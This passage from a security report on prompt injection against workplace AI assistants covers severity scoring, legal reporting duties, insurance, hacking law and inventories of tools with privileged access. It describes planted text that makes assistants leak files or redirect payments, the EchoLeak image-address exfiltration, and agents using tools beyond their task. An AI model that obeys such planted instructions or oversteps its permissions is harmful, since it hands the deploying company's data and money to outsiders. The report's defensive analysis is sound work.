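where B is the CVSS score, F is the sum of the ten factors, T reflects whether an exploit exists, and M reflects the strength of the company's defences. T is 0.97 if someone has demonstrated the attack. M is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose two assistants share a flaw that has a CVSS score of 7.0 and a demonstrated attack. One assistant only answers questions and has a factor sum of 2.5. The other acts on its own with powerful tools and has a factor sum of 7.

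| Assistant | Defences | AIVSS score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Weak | 7.7 | High |
| Acts alone | Weak | 9.0 | Critical |
| Acts alone | Strong | 6.1 | Medium |

This improves on a single published score because a company can see that limiting an assistant's tools reduces the severity even when it can't fix the flaw. OWASP recommends limiting the tools when most of the score comes from the assistant's abilities. But the last row depends heavily on someone's judgement that the defences are strong, and OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional.

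The ten factors also count equally, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as broad access to a company's cloud accounts. Read-only tools score zero on the tools factor, even though EchoLeak needed only read access. No factor measures how much money an assistant can pay out, so one with a $500 limit could get the same score as one with a $2 million limit.

Scores from different versions of the scoring system aren't comparable. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged the technical and agent-related scores and so reduced one technical score of 8.9 to 6.3. In version 0.8, the result could not fall below 8.9 unless the company claimed credit for its defences. The paper sets a good example by scoring each threat separately for each way of deploying the protocol.

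OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores or treating small differences between them as meaningful. A company also shouldn't multiply a score by a dollar figure, because the scores rank flaws for repair and don't estimate losses.

### What triggers a report

The main European and American rules have their own tests for whether a company must report an incident, so a severity score doesn't determine this. Most of these tests depend more on the harm than on how the attacker got in.

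| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after the company becomes aware of it |
| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for financial firms | A major incident involving the firm's information systems | Four hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
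| California's data breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days after discovery, to the people affected |
| Rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does |

The GDPR makes almost no distinction between an outsider planting a prompt, an employee misusing the assistant, and the assistant sending a file to the wrong person without being asked to. All three can be personal data breaches. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk and extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours, so companies should check which version of the rules applies.

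DORA is the exception, because the method of access can decide whether an incident counts as major. Under its detailed rules, an incident is major if "successful, malicious and unauthorised access" to the firm's systems may result in data loss. Otherwise, the incident must affect critical services and cross two of several thresholds, such as costs above €100,000 or an effect on more than 10% of the clients who use the service.

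Suppose planted text makes a bank's assistant send out the files of 300 customers, at a cost of €40,000. If this counts as malicious, unauthorised access, the bank has to report it under DORA on that ground alone. If it doesn't, because the attacker never entered the bank's systems and the assistant had permission to read the files, the incident may fall below the reporting thresholds. The first reading seems better to me, since the attacker obtained data they had no right to by controlling the bank's own assistant. Relying on the second reading would be a considerable risk to take to avoid one report. The bank would probably have to report the incident under GDPR either way.

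If no attacker caused the same leak, it would not count as malicious, so the bank would need to apply the other thresholds. Financial firms therefore have a reason to establish the cause quickly.

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers any "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that endangers the systems or their data. That is broad enough to include a planted email, even without a stolen password or a software flaw. It is harder to judge whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A single misdirected payment would rarely be material at a large company.

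A flaw is also different from a breach. If Microsoft is right that nobody exploited EchoLeak, its customers had no data breach to report, however high the flaw's score. When someone does exploit a hosted assistant, the customer may depend on the vendor to learn about it. The GDPR requires a vendor that handles personal data on a company's behalf to tell the company about a breach without undue delay.

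### Insurance

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, while others have begun to cover them explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusions concern injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they matter little for a stolen payment, which these policies rarely cover anyway.

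The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. If an accounting firm's assistant followed a planted instruction and leaked clients' tax records, the exclusion could leave the firm uninsured against the clients' lawsuits, even though its policy would have covered the same leak by an employee. By contrast, the cyber insurer Coalition has an endorsement that extends its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI.

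Money lost to fraud usually falls under a crime policy, and American courts have disagreed about how such policies apply to deceptive emails. In *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused cover to an accounting firm that had wired a client's money on emailed instructions from a fraudster. It held that sending an email is not, by itself, an unauthorised entry into the recipient's computer. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), which involved a policy with different wording, the Sixth Circuit found for a manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to someone posing as its supplier.

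Both cases involved a deceived employee. An assistant strengthens the policyholder's argument, because the email directs a program inside the company's systems rather than just informing a person. But it may weaken the argument if the policy covers only deception of an employee. No reported decision appears to have settled this for prompt injection. A company whose assistant can prepare or release payments should ask its insurer in writing, before it needs to claim, whether the policy covers losses caused by planted text, and under which clause.

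### Is persuading an assistant unauthorised access?

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. No court appears to have decided whether manipulating someone else's assistant meets that description.

The closest appellate ruling concerns a different problem, whether Amazon can keep another company's AI assistant off its site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for users, after telling Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. A district court granted an injunction in March 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, criticised the district court's decision for ignoring what was new about the case, including whether the law should treat an agent like a browser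 or like a human assistant using someone's login.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court based its decision on how Comet worked. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received directions in return, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity was not. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused, and limited its holding to the facts of the case.

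A defendant accused of prompt injection could try to use this reasoning to argue that they only sent an email and the victim's assistant opened the files. I doubt this would persuade many judges. Unlike an injection victim, Comet's users had asked for what the assistant did, and the court was partly worried about exposing ordinary shoppers to prosecution. But the argument isn't frivolous, because the attacker in a case like EchoLeak never communicates with the file store directly.

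The law professor Orin Kerr offers a better test in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), written before the appeal ruling. He argues that someone who uses another person's login is authorised only while acting as that person's agent, and that anyone who uses it for their own ends is in the same position as someone who stole or guessed the password. Kerr was writing about shared passwords, and an attacker who plants a prompt never has the victim's password. But the attacker still uses the victim's access for their own ends, so Kerr's reasoning suggests that this use is unauthorised.

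McCarthy's question matters here too. If an assistant is like a browser, an attacker who controls it accesses the files through a tool. If it is like a human assistant, the attacker has deceived someone who had access, which prosecutors would more naturally charge as fraud. Prosecutors may be able to avoid the question by using another part of the CFAA, which covers sending information or commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorisation and doesn't require the sender to access anything. That provision would fit planted text that makes an assistant delete records, but probably not text that only makes it copy them.

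Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 looks easier to apply to prompt injection, although no reported British decision appears to have done so. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An email that makes an assistant search through files causes a computer to perform a function, and the Act doesn't require the sender to log in.

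The defence would probably argue that a company with a public email address consents to receiving email. The High Court considered a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. It held that the owner's implied consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. That case concerned a different offence under the Act, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to emails written to hijack an assistant.

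If the attacker wanted money, British prosecutors might not need the Computer Misuse Act. The Fraud Act 2006 covers a false statement submitted to a system designed to respond to communications, "with or without human intervention", so a false claim about a supplier's bank account can be fraud even if only an assistant reads it.

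## What an inventory of AI tools with privileged access should record

Suppose a supplier calls the manufacturer about an unpaid invoice, and the clerk finds that the money went to an account nobody recognises. The IT department's list of AI tools has one line for the tool involved: "accounts-payable assistant, finance, approved March 2026". Whoever handles the incident needs to know what else the assistant could reach, who could supply text to it, and how to stop it before the next batch of payments, none of which is on the list.

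A useful inventory of AI tools has one record for each installation, rather than for each product, that lists what the installation can access and who is responsible for it. The same product can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Cline's issue-sorting assistant ran on Claude, which many companies use only to answer questions. It was dangerous because of what it could access and who could start it.

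### The fields and the reasons for them

Each record should name a person as owner, with a deputy, and state the tool's purpose. NIST recommends making a human responsible for an AI system's actions in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cyber security framework to AI. Reviewers can compare the tool's permissions with its stated purpose. Agents sometimes use powerful tools they don't need. In one of Goel's tests, an agent whose task required only reading and writing files used a command line in four of ten runs.

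The inventory should record each tool's model, vendor and version, because attack success rates vary widely between models and a vendor can change a hosted model without any action by the customer. It should also record whether the vendor chooses the version, and any older model the product falls back on. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, recommends controlling changes to prompts and standing instructions in the same way as changes to software, so the inventory should include their versions too.

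The identity is the account that other systems see when the assistant acts. An assistant may have its own account, share one with other programs, or borrow an employee's. According to NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish who did what. Agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account are a particular problem because they get broad access and are hard to track centrally.

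For each credential, the record should list the system it opens, where the company stores it and when it expires. It should never include the credential itself, because a secret key works for anybody who has it. NIST notes that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some companies also give long-lived credentials to agents that exist only briefly. An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a forgotten key.

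Effective permissions are what the assistant can actually do, which may be more than anyone meant to grant. The record should list reading, changing records, running code and making payments separately, with amounts for payments. The vendor's settings page won't show a password stored on the machine or an automated job with wider access that the assistant can start, so copying that page isn't enough. Goel adds an easily missed route, in which a job fails and writes a secret key into an error log that the agent can read. Testing from the assistant's own login, on a copy of the system if necessary, will find some of this hidden access.

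The field for who can supply input should name the least trusted person whose words can reach the assistant. For a shared mailbox, that is anyone with an email address. It is easy to list the tool's users and forget the people who wrote the web pages, CVs and calendar invitations it reads. I think this field is more important than almost any other, because few settings pages show this information and an investigator will struggle to work it out during an incident.

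Outward channels are the ways information can leave. They include email, shared documents that outsiders can open, and image addresses, the channel used in EchoLeak.

The record should also list connected tools and any memory the assistant has. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to restrict who can enable plugins and connectors, and to keep an inventory of those in use. A new connector can add permissions and a new source of hostile text. The owner should note what the assistant stores in memory, for how long, and whether users share that memory, because text planted in a shared memory can affect people who never opened the original document.

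Many assistants have a setting that lets them act without asking for approval. The record should give the setting's current state and who or what can change it. The Nx malware started developers' assistants with their permission checks off, so a record of the normal setting alone would have been misleading. If the assistant asks for approval, the owner should note how often, since NIST warns that agents that ask too much condition people to click "allow" without thinking. The record should also include any limits on spending and on the number of tool calls.

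An investigator needs to know which logs the company keeps, for how long, and whether the assistant could alter them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, tool calls, approvals and the data sources the assistant used. Brockway would also tag every tool call with the identity of the person or agent who requested it.

The steps for revoking access need a time measured in a drill. Cline's maintainers thought they had replaced all their exposed tokens when one still worked. A drill should therefore end with an attempt to use the old credential, and the clock should stop only when that attempt fails. For an assistant that can release payments, the most the company can lose after discovering an attack is

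further loss = payments per hour × amount of each × hours to revoke

If the assistant can release ten $1,000 payments an hour, the potential loss is $40,000 when revoking its access takes four hours and $2,500 when it takes 15 minutes.

The "worst credible action" field describes in one sentence the most harmful thing an outsider could get the assistant to do, with a dollar figure if possible. The owner has to consider the other fields together to write it, and it may be the only line a senior manager reads. Readers can use the date of the last review to judge how far to trust the rest of the entry.

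Thirteen fields are too many to record for every meeting summariser in a large company, so I would require six for every tool: owner and purpose, identity, effective permissions, who can supply its input, revocation, and last review. These are enough to start handling an incident and to find someone who can act. A tool that reads confidential data also needs a record of the channels through which it can send data out, and a tool in the highest risk tier needs all thirteen fields.

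### A complete record for the accounts-payable assistant

The manufacturer might fill in the record as follows, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | In the minimum set? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | The accounts-payable manager, by name, with a deputy. Matches invoices to contracts and prepares payments | Yes |
| Model, vendor and version | Hosted by the vendor, which chooses the model. Standing instructions, version 7 | No |
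| Identity | Its own service account, which all the clerks use | Yes |
| Credentials and expiry | Mailbox and contracts: tokens that last an hour. Finance system: a key with no expiry date | No |
| Effective permissions | Read: shared mailbox, contracts, supplier records. Write: draft payments. Run code: no. Pay: prepares payments but cannot release them | Yes |
| Who can supply its input | Anyone who can email the shared mailbox | Yes |
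| Outward channels | No email or web access. The payee sees the payment reference after release | Yes, because it reads contracts |
| Connected tools and memory | Mailbox reader, contract search, payment preparation. No memory between sessions | No |
| Action without approval | Prepares a whole batch once a clerk starts it. A clerk releases each payment. Only the finance system's administrator can change this | No |
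| Logs | All input, output and tool calls for 13 months, in a store the assistant cannot change | No |
| Revocation | Disable the account, cancel the finance key, confirm that a test call fails. Took 50 minutes in the October drill | Yes |
| Worst credible action | Redirects a day's batch of about ten payments, each up to the clerk's $10,000 limit, for a loss of $100,000 | No |
| Last review | 16 November 2026, after the vendor changed the model | Yes |

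Filling in the record has turned up some problems. The key to the finance system never expires, and cancelling it took most of the 50 minutes because only one administrator could do it. The assistant can also send small amounts of information outside the organisation, because it writes the reference that appears on the payee's bank statement. A planted instruction could make it put a few words from a confidential contract there.

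Three entries together raise the tool's risk tier. Anyone can supply the input, the tool can prepare payments, and the only approval is a release by a clerk who doesn't have to compare the account number with the supplier's record. None of these entries looks alarming on its own, since most companies have a mailbox that anyone can write to and many ordinary programs prepare payments.

A simple rule would put a tool in the top tier if outsiders can supply its input, it can cause a serious loss, and there is no independent check on the detail an attacker would change. Unlike Meta's Rule of Two, this rule depends on the size of the loss and the quality of the check. The accounts-payable assistant belongs in the top tier. If the finance system rejected any bank account that differed from the supplier's record, the assistant would drop a tier with no change to the model. The finance key and the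 slow revocation don't affect the tier, but they would make an attack last longer.

### What existing schemes ask for

Many official and industry schemes call for some kind of inventory, but few would produce a record like this one. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, calls for "mechanisms" to inventory AI systems, but its clause on inventories specifies no fields, so a list of product names could satisfy it. Brilliance Security Magazine's *AI Agent Ownership* adds that the framework's accompanying playbook suggests naming a person or team to maintain the inventory.

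NIST came closer in the Cyber AI Profile draft of December 2025, which gives separate advice on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. For cyber defence, it recommends an inventory of models, keys, agents and data, with "their integrations and permissions". For securing AI systems, which would cover the accounts-payable assistant, it recommends only standard practice and notes that embedded AI can be hard to identify. I can't see a good reason for the difference, since a record of permissions matters as much for an agent that prepares payments as for one that blocks network traffic. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and was still working through them in the spring (NIST, 2026).

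NIST's work on agents is the most relevant to prompt-level exploitation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each agent to the user it acts for and tracking where its prompts and data come from, so that an organisation can take this into account when deciding what the agent may do. It excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions, though EchoLeak showed that such a system can leak confidential data. The paper is only a proposal for a project. According to NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has published a summary of the comments it received and is still inviting more.

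NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that the plan included single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that the project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A search for the overlays should therefore include both "SI" and "AI".

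US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists the fields in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). They include each system's purpose, outputs, vendor and use of personal data. For high-impact uses, agencies must also report on testing, monitoring and fail-safes. The inventories have no field for the login a system uses, what it can change or who can supply its input.

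Agencies can also report 20 common uses collectively unless a use is high-impact. The 20 include sorting incoming email, generating code, handling help desk tickets and managing security controls. An agency could therefore use a single line to cover every assistant that reads email from strangers. Collective reporting is reasonable for inventories meant mainly to inform the public and help agencies coordinate, but a company that copied the format would have little information to use in an incident.

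Financial supervisors' rules on inventories mostly predate AI agents. The EU's DORA requires financial firms to keep inventories of their information and technology assets, map the links between them, and update the inventories after every major change. A bank that did this well would notice if its assistant connected a public mailbox to a payment system. DORA covers access rights in a separate requirement. In the United States, bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk suggested listing the type and source of each model's inputs. The regulators were concerned about bad data in models that estimate things like loan losses, but an inventory's input field could also record who can send an assistant hostile text.

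Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), lists an inventory of data, code, models and the tools that transform data as one control. Google intends it to prevent poisoned data and stolen or altered models, and assigns it to companies that create or store models. A company that rents a hosted assistant would therefore not have to keep an inventory under this control. Google covers agents' permissions and logs in separate controls, so a company could adopt all of them without combining the information in one record.

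A software bill of materials lists a product's components. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets, which can help a company find every product that contains a model with a known flaw. But these lists describe a product as its supplier ships it, not the access a company gives it. The accounts-payable assistant could have the same bill of materials whether its login allowed it only to read invoices or to release the whole payroll.

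Brockway, of the security company TrustedSec, proposes an inventory of the AI tools, the identities that use them and the data that leaves the company. This is closer to what people need when handling an incident, but it still leaves out who can send text to the tools.

| Scheme | Does it record permissions? | Does it record who can supply input? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not specified | Not specified |
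| NIST Cyber AI Profile, 2025 draft | Only for AI used in cyber defence | No |
| NIST agent identity proposal, 2026 | Yes | Yes, as the source of prompts and data |
| US federal use-case inventories | No | No |
| DORA | Under a separate requirement | No |
| US bank guidance on models, 2011 | No | Partly, as data sources |
| Google SAIF inventory control | Under a separate control | No |
| AI bills of materials | No | No |
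| Brockway's inventory | Partly, through identities | No |

### How to find the tools

A company that asks each department which AI tools it uses will miss many of them. Brockway writes that tools built into other software, added to browsers or made by business teams tend to be "discovered, not declared". Several kinds of evidence can help find these tools, but each will miss some.

| Evidence | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
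|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | New purchases | Free accounts, and AI features added to software the company already owns |
| Access grants | Outside tools connected to company accounts | Tools that do not use the company's sign-in system |
| Endpoint scans | Desktop programs, browser and code-editor extensions, local connectors | Agents that run on a vendor's computers, and personal devices |
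| Network logs | Traffic to known AI services | AI inside an approved service |
| Cloud security tools | AI services in the company's own cloud accounts | Tools on laptops and in outside services |

Access grants are probably the best place to start the inventory. When an employee lets an outside tool read their mail, the company's identity system usually logs the tool's name and permissions, which fill in part of the tool's record. The company should save a copy of the grants before cancelling any, since it may later need to establish what an unapproved tool could read.

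SecurityWeek's *AI Asset Inventories* describes most of these methods as slow and manual, and recommends specialised tools that monitor AI use continuously. Its author, Alastair Paterson, runs a company in that business, but he is right that a single search soon becomes outdated. NIST's draft profile suggests the less expensive step of separating internal network traffic by whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI tool produced it, which should make an unknown agent easier to notice.

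Blocking AI websites can make the problem look smaller than it is. CrowdStrike writes, in the post that launched its service for finding unapproved AI, that web filters often gave its customers a false sense of control. A filter may stop someone from opening a chatbot's website but miss an agent inside a code editor. Organisations can also miss activity in personal accounts, which partly explains why most of the large organisations affected by the Nx attack had not heard of the attack.

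AI features inside existing software are the hardest to catch because nobody has to install or buy anything. CrowdStrike describes vendors adding assistants through routine updates to products that a company approved long ago. The assistant may then inherit the product's access to company data before anyone has assessed the new feature. Someone should read the release notes and check the administrator's settings after each update to the few systems that hold the most sensitive data or can move money. Contracts can also require vendors to give notice of new AI features and leave them off by default.

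A company can find its AI tools more easily if it requires an inventory record before granting access. The team that issues logins can refuse to create an account or approve a connector until someone has filled in the minimum fields. It can then regularly compare the inventory with the live accounts, looking for accounts with no record, which may belong to unknown tools, and for records of tools that staff may have retired or moved to another login. These checks won't find an agent that uses an employee's account, so the company still needs endpoint scans.

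### How incomplete inventories are

One easily repeated claim is that companies have at least three times as many AI tools as they think. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes it to CrowdStrike's field data, applies it to enterprises in general, and even suggests telling the board that "our AI tools likely number three times what our records show".

CrowdStrike's original statement describes only one customer, which had counted 150 agents. CrowdStrike found more than 500, a ratio of about three to one. On its product page, CrowdStrike repeats the figure and cites only its own work for customers.

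CrowdStrike says it has yet to encounter an organisation with an accurate inventory. This is believable, since one missing browser extension makes an inventory inaccurate, but it doesn't establish a typical ratio. Companies that hire CrowdStrike to examine their AI security may also have more unrecorded tools than most. Another customer had approved no agents but had more than 70. CrowdStrike doesn't define an agent in either case, and a count that includes abandoned experiments could be far higher than a count of agents with working credentials.

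Other security vendors report similar gaps. IMPO's *Shadow AI Evolves into Leading Cyber Threat* cites ThreatDown research in which 74% of organisations had more AI tools running than they expected. ThreatDown's *74% of organizations are exposed to shadow AI* reports that companies assumed about 33% of their staff used AI tools, but the median was 58%. In Security Magazine, a Pathlock expert cites the company's finding that 51% of organisations are unsure whether they know of all their AI agents. That figure doesn't show how many agents they have missed.

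These figures are also a poor guide to privileged access, because an employee who uses a chatbot to polish a letter counts the same as one whose agent can run commands on a company server. A company with one unrecorded agent could be more exposed than a company with hundreds of unrecorded tools.

US federal agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to more complete reporting, including of research projects, and not to a major change in use. That rise makes up more than a quarter of the total increase, so the growth in the inventories overstates the growth in use.

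US agencies' AI inventories are often incomplete, even though the law requires agencies to keep them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 23 agencies' inventories and recommended that 15 of them add required information. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that early inventories had many inconsistencies and delays, but that they generally improved in 2024.

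A company can estimate its own gap with a method ecologists use to count animals. It searches for AI tools in two different ways and calculates

estimated total = A × B ÷ C

where A and B are the numbers of tools that each search finds, and C is the number that both find. If access grants reveal 60 tools, an endpoint scan reveals 50, and 30 appear in both, the estimate is 100. The searches have found 80 different tools between them, so about 20 are probably still missing. The formula assumes that appearing in one search doesn't affect a tool's chance of appearing in the other. An AI feature inside approved software may escape both, in which case the true total is higher.

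### Keeping the record accurate and private

One objection to a detailed inventory is that it will soon be wrong. Brockway argues that quarterly reviews no longer keep pace with AI tools, and a rough calculation supports him. If changes happen at random, the average share of records that are out of date is

share out of date = 1 − (1 − e⁻ᶜ) ÷ c

where c is the average number of changes to a tool between reviews and e is about 2.718. Suppose each tool changes twice a year, through a new connector, a wider permission or a different model.

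| Time between reviews | Changes per tool between reviews | Average share of records out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 2 | 57% |
| Three months | 0.5 | 21% |
| A week | 0.04 | 2% |

Software can check accounts, expiry dates, granted permissions and connectors against the live systems every day. A person has to judge who can supply the input and what the worst credible action is, so the owner should review both judgments when any of the automatically checked fields changes. For example, if someone connects the accounts-payable assistant to a second mailbox, the owner should have to state who can write to that mailbox.

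A complete inventory needs protection because it would be very useful to an attacker, who could learn which assistant handles payments, how to send it text and how long the company takes to stop it. This risk is the other objection to having an inventory, but it is a weak one. Brodt and colleagues describe how planted text can make an assistant report what it can reach, so an attacker may learn much of this anyway. Without an inventory, the company's own staff would have to work it out during the attack.

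Most employees need to see only a tool's name, owner and approved uses, while the incident team needs the full record. OMB similarly lets agencies leave sensitive details out of the public version of an inventory. The incident team should also keep an offline copy in case an attack makes the company's systems unavailable. Changes to top-tier records should require a second person's approval, because an intruder who could edit the inventory might mark a live agent as retired.

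The company should also keep the inventory away from any assistant that reads outside text. One email with planted instructions might be enough to extract the inventory from a general office assistant that was given access so staff could easily ask which tools can reach the finance system.
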